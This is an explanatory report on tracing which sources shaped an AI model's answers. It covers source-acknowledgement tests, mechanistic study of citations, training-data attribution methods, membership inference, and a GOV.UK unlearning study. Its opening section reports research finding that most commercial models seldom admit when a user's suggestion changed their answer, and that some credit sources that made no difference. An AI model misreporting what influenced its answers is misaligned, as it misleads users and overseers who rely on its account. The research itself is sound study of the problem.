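Suppose a source changed 40 of a model's 100 answers. The model named the source in 28 of those 40 and in 6 of the other 60. Its omission rate is 12 out of 40, or 30%, and its false-attribution rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%. Its balanced accuracy is 80%. A model that always named the source, or never did, would score 50%.

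A user can't judge how far to trust a source line from balanced accuracy alone, because the line's reliability also depends on how often the source changes the answer. In this example, 28 of the 34 lines that name the source (82%) are right. If the source had changed only 10 of the 100 answers and the error rates stayed the same, the model would name it correctly 7 times and wrongly 9 times, so only 44% of those lines would be right.

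Zhou and colleagues tested eleven commercial models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. They asked each question once with a correct suggestion from the user and once with a wrong one.

| Model | Omission rate | False-attribution rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 23% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69% | 7% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 5% | 57% |
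| GPT-5 | 84% | 3% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 80% | 9% | 56% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 83% | 4% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 2% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 3% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 1% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 65% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 0% | 50% |

When a user's suggestion changed their answer, most of the models seldom attributed the change to it. GPT-5 mini usually did, but it attributed its answer to the suggestion almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference.

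These scores are for users' suggestions, and models seem to treat supplied documents differently. Eight of the models also took a smaller test in which the operator's instructions included a note giving the answer as context. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which almost never credited a user, credited the note every time it influenced the answer and 60% of the time when it didn't. Five of the other seven models credited the note in at least 29% of the cases where it made no difference. When given passages that supported a wrong answer, the open model Qwen3-8B similarly credited them in 98% of the cases where they influenced its answer and 65% of the cases where they didn't. An assistant that answers from retrieved pages may therefore be more likely to give a page too much credit than too little.

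Zhou and colleagues then trained four small open models to report more accurately whether a piece of information had influenced their answers. They ran each model with and without the information to test its influence, and corrected the last line of the model's own response to match. They left the reasoning and the answer unchanged and trained the model on the corrected response. The examples covered users' suggestions, retrieved passages, the output of software tools and answers from another AI.

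| Model | Balanced accuracy before | After | Omission rate after | False-attribution rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49% | 86% | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80% | 90% | 6% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60% | 87% | 7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62% | 85% | 19% | 12% |

This table covers users' suggestions on a test of 105 questions. The trained models scored 79% to 81% on the 1,708 questions also given to the commercial models, well above GPT-5.5. With the misleading passages, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 66% to between 77% and 84%, mainly because it credited fewer passages that had made no difference.

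Part of the task is easy because models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. A rule that attributes the answer to the user whenever it matches the suggestion therefore scores 76% to 89%. But the rule is useless for separating matching answers that the suggestion influenced from those the model would have given anyway. On matching answers, the three main trained models scored 69% to 82%, compared with 50% for guessing.

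The results depended heavily on what the training covered. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, it scored 74% there but only 50% in the final answer that users see. Training only on users' suggestions lowered its score on tool outputs from 72% to 53%. Even the full training did little to improve its score on information in the operator's instructions, which is a problem for developers who put official guidance there.

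The study also shares the weakness of removal tests. If a model reads a page but would have given the same answer without it, the test counts the page as having no influence, and the correct line is "none". A line that reads "none" therefore doesn't guarantee that the model ignored the page, or that its answer will stay the same when the page changes. Zhou and colleagues still regard rerunning the model as the standard for judging these statements. Their method takes four extra runs for each source, which is a lot of computation to do for every answer, but a developer can do it on a sample before launch.

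### Inside one small model

Tests that change the prompt can show that a citation is unfaithful without explaining why the model added it. In June 2026, van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that control whether it cites. They asked the model each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how this changed the model's likelihood of starting a citation.

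For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The model's early layers matched "Uganda" in the question with "Uganda" in the document. Parts of the middle layers passed this signal on, and later layers used it to make a citation more likely relative to a full stop. Disrupting a single component in the middle layers could remove more than 60% of the effect, but no single component could reliably produce a citation by itself.

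Van Dort and Heuss could also change whether the model cited a document. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening another set by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On harder questions that needed several documents, strengthening the relevant components raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

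The researchers expected that if the model cited documents because it had used them, its internal state at the answer word would be decisive for the citation. That state wasn't among the strongest influences, so they think citing may not depend on answering. But they didn't trace how the model produced the answer, and the two processes may well overlap, since strengthening the citation components also raised the share of correct answers on the harder questions from 55% to 64%.

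A study of one small model can show that a mechanism exists in that model and give researchers something to look for in others, but it can't show how often commercial assistants cite for the same reason, especially those that add citations in a separate step. Even for Llama, the role of name matching is uncertain, because the document that named Uganda also contained the answer. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would better test whether the name alone is enough to produce a citation.

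## Tracing a remembered answer to documents in the training data

When an assistant answers from memory, a tester has no page in the prompt to remove or alter, and can only look for the source in the training data. Most companies keep this data private, but a few developers publish all of theirs, including the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes the OLMo models. When the data is public, researchers can search for text that matches the answer, estimate how much each document influenced the answer, or train a program to recognise the document that supports it.

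### Searching for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Ai2 that highlights the parts of an answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. For an OLMo 2 model with 32 billion weights, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. It takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. It also works with the newer Olmo 3, as Willison noted when Ai2 released that model.

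The search is fast because the developers listed every position in the training text in advance, sorted by the text that follows it. To look up a phrase, the software starts in the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase belongs earlier or later, and repeats this in the remaining half. A list of a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. The software starts a search at each token of the answer, looking for the text from there to the end. The training data rarely contains all of that text, so the search usually ends between two neighbouring entries. The entry that shares more opening words with the text gives the longest match from that token.

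Many of these matches are everyday phrases. To find the more distinctive ones, the tool multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. For example, a phrase of two tokens that each make up 0.01% of the training text (a product of one in 100 million) ranks above a phrase of three tokens that each make up 1% (one in a million). The tool then retrieves up to ten documents for each match it keeps and sorts them with BM25, a standard keyword search method that gives more weight to rare words.

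Liu and colleagues tested the tool on 98 conversations. GPT-4o judged that 63% of the documents displayed first were relevant, as were 55% of the top five. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers had used the same judge to choose the tool's settings. A human expert who rated an earlier version put the corresponding figures at 63% and 46%. The standard for relevance was also loose. A passage about a side effect of treatment would count as relevant to a question about the symptoms of breast cancer.

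A matching document may not support the answer. A forum post could contain the words "an adult passport is valid for ten years" and then call this a myth. The match also doesn't show that the document caused the answer, since the model could have learned the phrase elsewhere or put it together from common words. Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that a match shows either support or cause. GeekWire quotes Hanna Hajishirzi of Ai2 as saying, "we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense." That intuition is reasonable for a long, unusual passage but weak for a common sentence.

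The tool also misses paraphrases. "Adult passports expire after a decade" has the same meaning as the GOV.UK sentence but shares almost none of its wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows the same problem in code with renamed variables. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's ranking score was about 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method's. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many other files also contained.

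*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a search that allows for replaced, added or missing words and still covers trillions of tokens in under 0.3 seconds. But it looks for similar sequences of words, so it could still miss a thoroughly rewritten sentence.

### Estimating influence

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate a training document's effect on an answer without retraining the model. Retraining takes a lot of computation even on a small scale. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effects of removing 50 training examples, one at a time, from the data for a small model, GPT-2. It repeated the experiment 50 times to average out random differences between training runs, which required training 2,550 models.

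An influence function needs only the finished model:

influence of document z on answer q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. ∇L is the gradient of the loss, a list that gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. The gradient for z therefore shows how training on the document would change the weights, and the gradient for q shows which changes would make the answer more or less likely. The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A high score means that training on the document changed the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

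H is the Hessian, a table of how the slope of the loss for each weight changes as that weight or any other moves, averaged over the training data. A high value for a weight means that the rest of the data constrain it tightly, so one document can't move it far. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this.

Suppose a model has two weights and the answer's gradient is (2, 1). Document A's gradient is (3, 0) and document B's is (0, 2). Without the Hessian, A scores 6 and B scores 2. If the Hessian is included and the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, A's score drops to 1.5 and B's stays at 2, so B becomes the more influential document.

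A real model's table is far too big to use in full. With 8 billion weights, it would have 64 billion billion entries and take up about 128 million terabytes at two bytes each, so researchers approximate it. The simplest method, GradSim, leaves the Hessian out and compares gradients directly. K-FAC handles each layer of the model separately and builds its part of the table from two much smaller ones. TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues developed for the 8-billion-weight model mentioned earlier, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers and estimates the curvature from how the gradients vary across many texts. It also scales all gradients to the same length, because long, irrelevant documents otherwise tend to rank highest.

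Even when compressed, the gradients for 365 million training passages, or 160 billion tokens, took up 87 terabytes. At the same rate, gradients for the 15 trillion tokens used to train some current models would take up about 8,000 terabytes.

The estimates are also rough for reasons other than storage. The formula assumes that training continued until no small change in the weights could reduce the loss, but developers of large models usually stop earlier. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting training data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, found that scores calculated from untrained models could still be informative. An untrained model hasn't learned anything from the documents, so these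 scores must partly measure resemblance between texts.

### Influential passages that don't contain the fact

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with ordinary search on about 5,400 facts. They first checked whether the ten highest-ranked passages included one that supported the fact. They then trained the finished model a little further on each of those passages separately and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

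| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko, a search by meaning | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that contained the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had over 2.5 times as much effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia, sentences known to contain the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar retrieved raised it by 0.90.

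A passage can make an answer more likely without stating the fact. When a model is asked where someone died, every mention of Addis Ababa makes that city a slightly more likely answer. At least part of the answer's name appeared in 62% of the passages TrackStar ranked highest. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a living professor in California with the same first name. The model may have associated the name with Ethiopia and guessed the capital.

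Another explanation is that the model may have learned a common fact early in training. Once the model predicts the fact well, passages that repeat it produce small gradients. This also affects the comparison in the table, because further training measures what a passage can still add to the finished model. A passage from which the model first learned the fact could score close to zero, so keyword search may have found more of the true origins than the right-hand column shows.

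Removing data is a fairer test, and it gives influence methods some support. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that a model's accuracy on the facts fell when researchers removed the ten examples that influence methods ranked highest and retrained the model, although simple search again found more of the supporting examples.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia and used K-FAC to find the ten most influential sentences for facts such as Paris being the capital of France. Only 19% of the sentences named both Paris and France, or the equivalent pair, while 66% named just one of them. Scaling all gradients to the same length also gave too much weight to fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Of the three approximations they tried, TrackStar was the best for facts, K-FAC was the most consistent across facts and grammar, and GradSim was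 the worst.

The mismatch may shrink in better models. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's choices contained the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the first paper to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million weights, also found that patterns of influence varied greatly with model size. The researchers had analysed an AI assistant's answers using models smaller than the one that wrote them, and were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the larger model.

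Tracing wrong answers is most useful to developers who want to correct the training data. Chang and colleagues examined 1,592 questions that their model got wrong. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar's top ten passages included one that supported the model's answer, but many of those answers were acceptable, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key said comedian. For most of the other mistakes, the top passages only partly matched the question, which suggests that the model was guessing. Developers will therefore often find no false page to delete.

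### Training on the answer and checking the documents

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich reverse the usual approach by measuring how training on the answer would change the model's loss on each document. They make two copies of the model and train each for ten steps, one to make the answer more likely and the other to make it less likely. They then run every training passage through both copies and rank the passages by how much the loss differs. The method assumes that influence works in both directions, so the passages most affected by training on the answer are also those that most influenced the answer.

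In one example, a small model wrote that ancient Rome was a civilisation "centered on the city of Rome". The method's top-ranked passage was from Wikipedia and contained that exact phrase. Berdoz and colleagues also tested the method on four sentences generated by a model trained on old books. They removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked passages and retrained the model. This made the sentences less likely than removing the passages chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar did. Four sentences are a small sample, but few studies of this kind retrain the model.

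TrackStar did badly in these experiments. Training the Wikipedia model further on TrackStar's top ten passages changed a sentence's probability by 9%, the same as training it on ten random passages. The change was 57% for BM25's top ten and 78% for the new method's. This conflicts with Chang and colleagues' results, but Berdoz and colleagues used much smaller models, left out one of TrackStar's corrections, and counted both increases and decreases in probability.

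The method has to run the whole training corpus through the model twice for every answer. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running it through the model once, so tracing one answer would take about two-thirds as much computation as training the model. The method also scores each passage separately, so it can miss passages that influenced the answer only in combination.

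### Learning to recognise the supporting document

*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) used invented facts so that the researchers would know where their models had learned each one. AI models wrote 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places, organisations and other things that don't exist. The researchers then trained nine open models further on these articles and asked them five short questions about each article. If a model answered correctly, it had almost certainly learned the answer from the invented text.

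To make the search difficult, they also added paraphrases of each article, which count as correct sources, and "anti-documents", which keep the name, topic and much of the wording but omit or change the facts needed for the answers. A method that relies only on text similarity will rank anti-documents highly, although they don't support the answer.

The researchers trained a small program to distinguish an answer's true source from other documents, including the anti-documents. It converts an answer and a document into vectors, using the model's internal signals, text embeddings or both. Training moves the answer's vector closer to its true source's vector and away from those of the other documents. The researchers trained the program on answers about 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest.

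The main measure, Recall@10, is the share of answers for which a correct source appears among the ten highest-ranked documents. It averaged 37.3% for the best existing search method in each test and 52.2% for the new program. For plainly worded questions, the new program raised the score from 55.7% to 77.2%. The averages also include altered prompts, which made the wording of the question and answer less helpful for finding the source. On the hardest kind of altered prompt, the new program raised the score only from 12.0% to 17.7%.

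This would be useful to an auditor who can read ten candidates, but the test was easier than tracing an ordinary fact. The program searched a few thousand articles and their variants, while OLMo's training data contain billions of documents. It was also trained on anti-documents like those in the test. And each fact came from a single article and its variants, so the right answer was clear, which it isn't for passports. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is evidence that a document supports the answer but doesn't prove that the document caused it.

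### Models built to be traceable

Some developers are trying to make tracing easier by changing the model itself. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a design from Harvard and the company Guide Labs. Just before PRISM chooses a word, it compares its internal state with thousands of learned patterns called prototypes. It keeps the few that match best, and each adds to the scores of certain words. A remainder term covers whatever the prototypes don't explain. Training keeps every prototype close to real passages in the data, so a user can see which prototypes raised a word's score and read the associated passages.

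The largest PRISM model has 1.6 billion weights. On standard tests, PRISM models did better than ordinary models of the same size or came within 2.5 percentage points of them. Tracing a word to training examples was about 500 times faster than with older methods using the same amount of memory.

But a prototype represents a pattern that many documents share. One prototype completes place names, adding "Francisco" or "Diego" after "San". For "An adult passport is valid for ten", the active prototypes might concern lengths of time or official documents, and the passages behind them might not mention passports. PRISM also traces one word at a time. Ley and colleagues leave it to future work to trace whole statements to documents and to test further whether the results match what happens when a model is retrained.

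Guide Labs also built a larger model, Steerling-8B. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents it as able to trace its output to concepts and training data. The two kinds of tracing work differently. Steerling's concepts are part of the calculation that produces each word, so the software can work out exactly how much each concept contributed. To find training data, it converts part of the answer into a vector and looks for similar vectors in an index of about 11 billion chunks of training text. A separate embedding model produced the vectors in that index.

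This is much like the search step in an assistant that retrieves documents, except that it happens after the answer and searches the training data. It can find paraphrases that OLMoTrace would miss, but it doesn't calculate whether a chunk affected the answer. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and call the method "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". They report that the index recovers 96.8% of test chunks in the top ten, but those tests used chunks already in the index as queries. The result shows that compressing the vectors did little harm, but it doesn't show that the tool finds the origins of answers.

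*DebugLM* (2026) has a more limited aim, training a model with tags so that it can name the dataset behind an answer. This needs far less memory than learning a label for every document, since four bits are enough to distinguish 16 datasets. But the tags may not always be necessary, because in the paper's own tests with Llama-3-8B, a simple measure of shared wording identified the right dataset 94% of the time.

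### Does a common fact have a source?

Probably no single page taught a model that adult passports last ten years, so better methods won't identify one. Suppose 5,000 training pages contain the rule and a model needs to see any ten of them to learn it. The model would still learn the rule if 4,990 of those pages were removed, and more than 10³⁰ different sets of ten would have been enough. Yuan and colleagues had the same problem when a prompt contained a few copies of a fact, but a tester can find and cover every copy in a prompt.

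The order of training adds to the difficulty. In this example, the model learns the rule from the first ten pages, and the other 4,990 only repeat it. Developers usually shuffle their data, so different pages would have received the credit if the shuffle had been different.

A group of documents can have a clear effect even when no single one does. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with their Wikipedia data. For each fact their model had learned, they deleted every sentence they could find that named both parts of it, such as Warsaw and Poland, as well as sentences that named only one part if that name was not too common. They then trained a second model on the remaining text. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

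That small drop is the net result of larger changes. The first model answered about 660 of the questions correctly, and the second got 261 of those (about 40%) wrong. The second also correctly answered about 160 that the first had missed, partly because the deletions had removed tempting wrong answers. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, since the two models saw their training text in different orders. Both models answered about 400 questions correctly, even though the second was trained without nearly every sentence that could have stated those answers directly. The filter will have missed some sentences, and the second model may have guessed other answers from indirect evidence, which was easier because the questions were multiple choice.

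For widespread facts and habits, it therefore makes more sense to ask which kinds of document influenced the model. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes researchers who did this for social reasoning by adding up influence estimates across the training data. A similar study of passport answers might find that travel sites had far more influence than GOV.UK. An official publisher could act on that finding even if nobody could identify the individual pages.

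A tracing tool should state what kind of link it has found. "Contains the same words", "supports the answer" and "may have influenced the answer" are different claims, and a heading such as "Sources" suggests all of them. The tool should also give the number of matches. When a phrase appears more than ten times, OLMoTrace shows a random ten matches, so a user could mistake ten pages out of 5,000 for the only ones. The software can already get the total from the sorted list with almost no extra computation.

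*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method produces the result they want. In a dispute over royalties, for example, a publisher could point to word-for-word matches while the developer pointed to low influence scores. A tool that named its method and showed where other methods disagreed would make this harder.

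For the passport sentence, a truthful display might read: "About 5,000 training documents contain this rule. Here are ten of them. We can't tell which ones the model learned it from." For the white stitching thread in old passports, the display might show the one guidance document that mentions the thread and report that an influence estimate also ranks that document first. If the search finds no supporting document, the tool should report that and warn that the model may have guessed, instead of showing the nearest match.

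## Finding out what a closed model was trained on

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep their training data private, so a publisher who wants to know whether one of them trained on her pages has to test the model from outside. She can ask it to continue a passage, or measure how well it predicts the text. If a company has released a model's weights but not its data, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, she can also train the model to forget the text and see which answers change.

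### Prompting for a remembered passage

The simplest test is to give the model the beginning of a passage and check whether it produces the rest word for word. Success is weaker evidence that the model trained on the passage when the rest is easy to guess. Suppose the model has to produce 25 tokens of a passage it has never seen. If it has a 50% chance of guessing each token, it will get them all right about once in 33 million attempts. If it has a 95% chance, as it might with a standard copyright notice, it will succeed 28% of the time. Completing "An adult passport is valid for" with "ten years" is therefore no evidence that a model trained on GOV.UK.

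Even when a model reproduces a long passage word for word, its training data may not have contained an exact copy. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and retrained the models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. Some passages had survived as near-copies or in shorter pieces, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen it. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the retrained models completed only about 1% of the passages.

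Researchers have also produced false positives on purpose. By training a model further on specially prepared texts, such as overlapping fragments, they got it to recite six chosen passages that, by the usual definition, weren't in its training data. A developer could use the same method and then truthfully say that its data doesn't contain a text its model can recite.

A long, distinctive recitation is still good evidence that the training data contained the passage or something very close to it, but it doesn't show which website the passage came from. Many recitations aren't distinctive. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran the same kind of test on a small OLMo 2 model and found that many of the passages the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate.

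A model's failure to recite a page proves much less than a successful recitation does. By the estimate given earlier, an 8-billion-weight model can memorise only about one bit for every 500 tokens of its training text, so it can't recite most of the pages it trained on.

Researchers can interpret a recitation rate by comparing it with the rate for text the model can't have seen. *Many-Shot Regurgitation (MSR) Prompting* (2024) made this comparison for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, using material from before and after the models' training cutoffs. The models reproduced more of the older material, which suggests they had trained on collections like it but doesn't show whether they had trained on any particular page.

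### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data without requiring the model to recite it. Most methods start from the loss, which is low when the model predicts a text well. Training on a text lowers its loss, but simple or repetitive texts have a low loss anyway. A method called Zlib corrects for this by dividing the loss by the size of the text after ordinary file compression:

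score = loss on the text / compressed size of the text

The tester picks a threshold and treats texts that score below it as training data. To find out how often such tests are right, researchers need a model whose training data is public. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared 18 methods on Ai2's OLMo 2 models. They matched training texts with new texts of similar wording and, where possible, similar quality and date. They also rejected a new text if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data.

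The best methods scored 0.68 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, as with the citation checkers described earlier. The table shows Zlib's results for texts from three stages of training. Developers use general web pages and other bulk text in the first stage, add selected material in the second, and teach the model to follow instructions in the third.

| Model size (weights) | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
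|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 7 billion | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 13 billion | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 32 billion | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Detection works best for the second stage, mainly because that stage includes curated maths problems, which are much easier to detect than other texts. A GOV.UK page would probably enter training with the general web text, where Zlib averaged 0.59. If the scores of training texts and new texts both follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of new texts would catch only about 17% of training texts. A publisher who thought it 50% likely that a model had trained on her page could raise her estimate to about 63% after a positive result, which is too low to support an accusation.

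*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for results like these. Training usually uses each text once, among a vast number of others, so the text may leave little trace. New texts also share many phrases with old ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart. The second problem is severe for official rules, because newspapers and advice sites repeat them.

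Some published tests have appeared to give better results than this because they compared texts from different periods. A common design used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and articles from after 2023 as new text. Someone who did the same with GOV.UK pages could separate the two groups by the tax years they mention, without running the model. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, checked six datasets with a program that used only which words each text contained. They found strong differences between the supposed training texts and new texts in every dataset that researchers had assembled after the model's training. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched their own texts, the methods' scores changed by up to 0.42, more than the gap between chance and the best result in the table.

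Stronger tests exist, but outsiders can rarely use them because they involve training several comparison models to learn what scores to expect. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that one such method easily beat chance on language models, after a "substantial effort". Few publishers could afford to train even one model as large as the one they want to test.

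A publisher who plans ahead can run a simpler test. She generates 100 random reference codes, publishes one on her page and keeps the rest secret. When a new model comes out, she measures the probability it assigns to each code. If the published code wasn't in the training data, it has only a 1% chance of ranking first. Because she chose it at random, its date and style can't explain a positive result. But training on a code that appears only once may not noticeably raise its probability, and many commercial models don't provide the probabilities she needs. A positive result could also mean that the model was trained on a copy of her page rather than the page itself.

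### Making a model forget GOV.UK

Someone who has a model's weights but not its training data can't remove a page and retrain the model, but can try unlearning, which means training the model further so that it predicts the chosen text badly. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit organisation, used this method to study government websites. In *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider*, Majithia and Simperl (2024) asked how much worse models would answer questions about benefits if they hadn't been trained on the relevant official pages.

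They chose 20 pages, including 11 about Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, and four about Child Benefit. All the pages were in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers draw on. The researchers then ran 1,000 steps of unlearning on five small models: two versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2B, and one of Qwen 2.5 3B. Each step had two aims:

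loss on the official pages: higher than before

loss on unrelated text: about the same as before

The unrelated text came from a Wikipedia article on English constitutional law and was meant to keep the model from losing its general command of English.

Each model answered 18 questions about British welfare and one control question about welfare in the United States, before and after unlearning. Majithia graded all 190 answers by hand against an answer key based on the official pages. Knowledge errors rose by 42.6% on average, while the models' fluency and their answers to the control question hardly changed. The error count included missing details as well as false statements, so false advice may not have risen by the same amount.

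Unlearning had no effect on answers about mental health support for veterans, but greatly worsened answers about claiming Child Benefit in another country. For each question, Majithia and Simperl counted how many of the first ten non-government pages in a Google search contained the answer. The more pages contained it, the less effect unlearning tended to have. They conclude that models depend on government websites most for subjects that few other sites cover.

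That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Unlearning makes the model less likely to produce the official pages' sentences, and the model may lose a fact in the process regardless of where it learned it. If a model had learned about Child Benefit entirely from a charity's website, training it to predict the GOV.UK page badly could still damage its answers. Researchers could even run the procedure on a page written after the model's training ended. The pattern across questions fits this explanation too, because a fact that appeared many times in the training data may be harder to remove by any method.

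The control question and the constitutional law article can't rule this out, because both are too far from British benefits to show whether the models had lost knowledge of benefits in general. A better control question would be about a benefit that the 20 pages didn't cover, such as the State Pension. A second control could be to repeat the unlearning with a charity's pages on the same rules, or with newly written ones. If errors rose just as much, the original result would reflect the unlearning of the facts themselves, not anything specific to GOV.UK.

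The answer key is also a problem. Majithia and Simperl illustrate their grading with a question from a single parent of two who has a low-paid part-time job and asks how Child Benefit might affect her other benefits. Before unlearning, the instruction-following version of Llama produced the answer that her Universal Credit would fall by the amount of her Child Benefit, because Child Benefit counts as income. They marked this as correct, but it is wrong, because the Universal Credit Regulations 2013 list the kinds of income that reduce an award and Child Benefit isn't among them. Child Benefit does count towards the benefit cap, a separate limit on the total that some households can receive.

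After unlearning, the model correctly said that Child Benefit is usually paid in addition to other benefits. It then said that claiming certain other benefits might affect her Child Benefit, which the researchers rightly marked as an error. But their explanation wrongly says that all households earning under £50,000 a year receive Child Benefit at a flat rate. The income test applies to the higher earner, not the household, and the threshold had risen to £60,000 in April 2024.

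With correct marking, the quoted parts of both answers contain an error, so this example doesn't show that unlearning made the model worse. It is only one of 95 pairs of answers, but the paper gives the interaction between these two benefits as a leading example of a subject where models need official pages. A second grader who knew the benefits system might have caught the mistake. The paper also doesn't mention hiding from the grader which answers came after unlearning.

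The study therefore shows only that, by one person's count, small models' answers about benefits got worse after training that suppressed the text of 20 official pages. It doesn't show how much the models had learned from those pages, and larger models may behave differently.

### Recalling figures from data.gov.uk

Majithia and Simperl also tested whether models could recall statistics from data.gov.uk, the government's portal for published datasets. They gave the models unfinished sentences, such as one about how often police in England and Wales stopped and searched Black people in 2020/21, and checked whether the next number was right. Some prompts included one or five figures from earlier years. The tests covered five datasets from the portal and used the Bank of England's interest rate and the UK population, which are both widely reported, as controls.

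| Model family | Controls recalled | data.gov.uk figures recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 26 | 3 of 65 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 of 26 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0 of 26 | 2 of 65 |

The models recalled a figure from the portal in only 5 of 195 tests, and the paper concludes that data.gov.uk "is not a data provider for AI". But Gemma and Qwen also failed nearly every control test. They could rarely give even the Bank of England's interest rate, so their failure to recall rail injury statistics is almost no evidence of whether they were trained on those statistics. In another 13 tests, the model declined to answer, which the researchers say isn't evidence that it lacks the information.

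The Llama results are more informative. Llama recalled 62% of the control figures, which were widely reported, and 5% of those from the portal. The recall test can't show whether Llama was trained on the portal's files and retained little, or was never trained on them. The paper points out that web crawlers often miss downloadable files, which is a good reason to suspect the second explanation.

The five successes are also weak evidence. All were for the share of English households with a working smoke alarm, and four came from prompts that included earlier figures. If the share changes little from year to year, a model could guess it from those figures. Even if the model did recall the statistic, that wouldn't identify the portal as the source, because news reports and other official sites repeat some of the same statistics.

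Recall has been more useful in lawsuits about distinctive material. Majithia and Simperl describe how Getty Images sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion and included an output that reproduced Getty's watermark. The watermark is strong evidence that the training data contained Getty's images, because it would be unlikely to appear otherwise, but it doesn't identify a particular photograph.

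The Open Data Institute used the study to argue that general-purpose models aren't accurate enough for citizens' questions and that the government should publish data in forms that AI developers can easily use. Both conclusions may well be right, but they need better support than the 42.6% figure or the 5 successes in 195 tests.

### What developers have to disclose

Two laws now require developers to disclose information about their training data. One, the EU's AI Act, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used. Under the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, they must name large public datasets, describe their web crawlers and say when they collected the data. They must also list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Small companies can list fewer domains. Developers of models released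 before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of items, the collection dates and whether the data includes copyrighted material.

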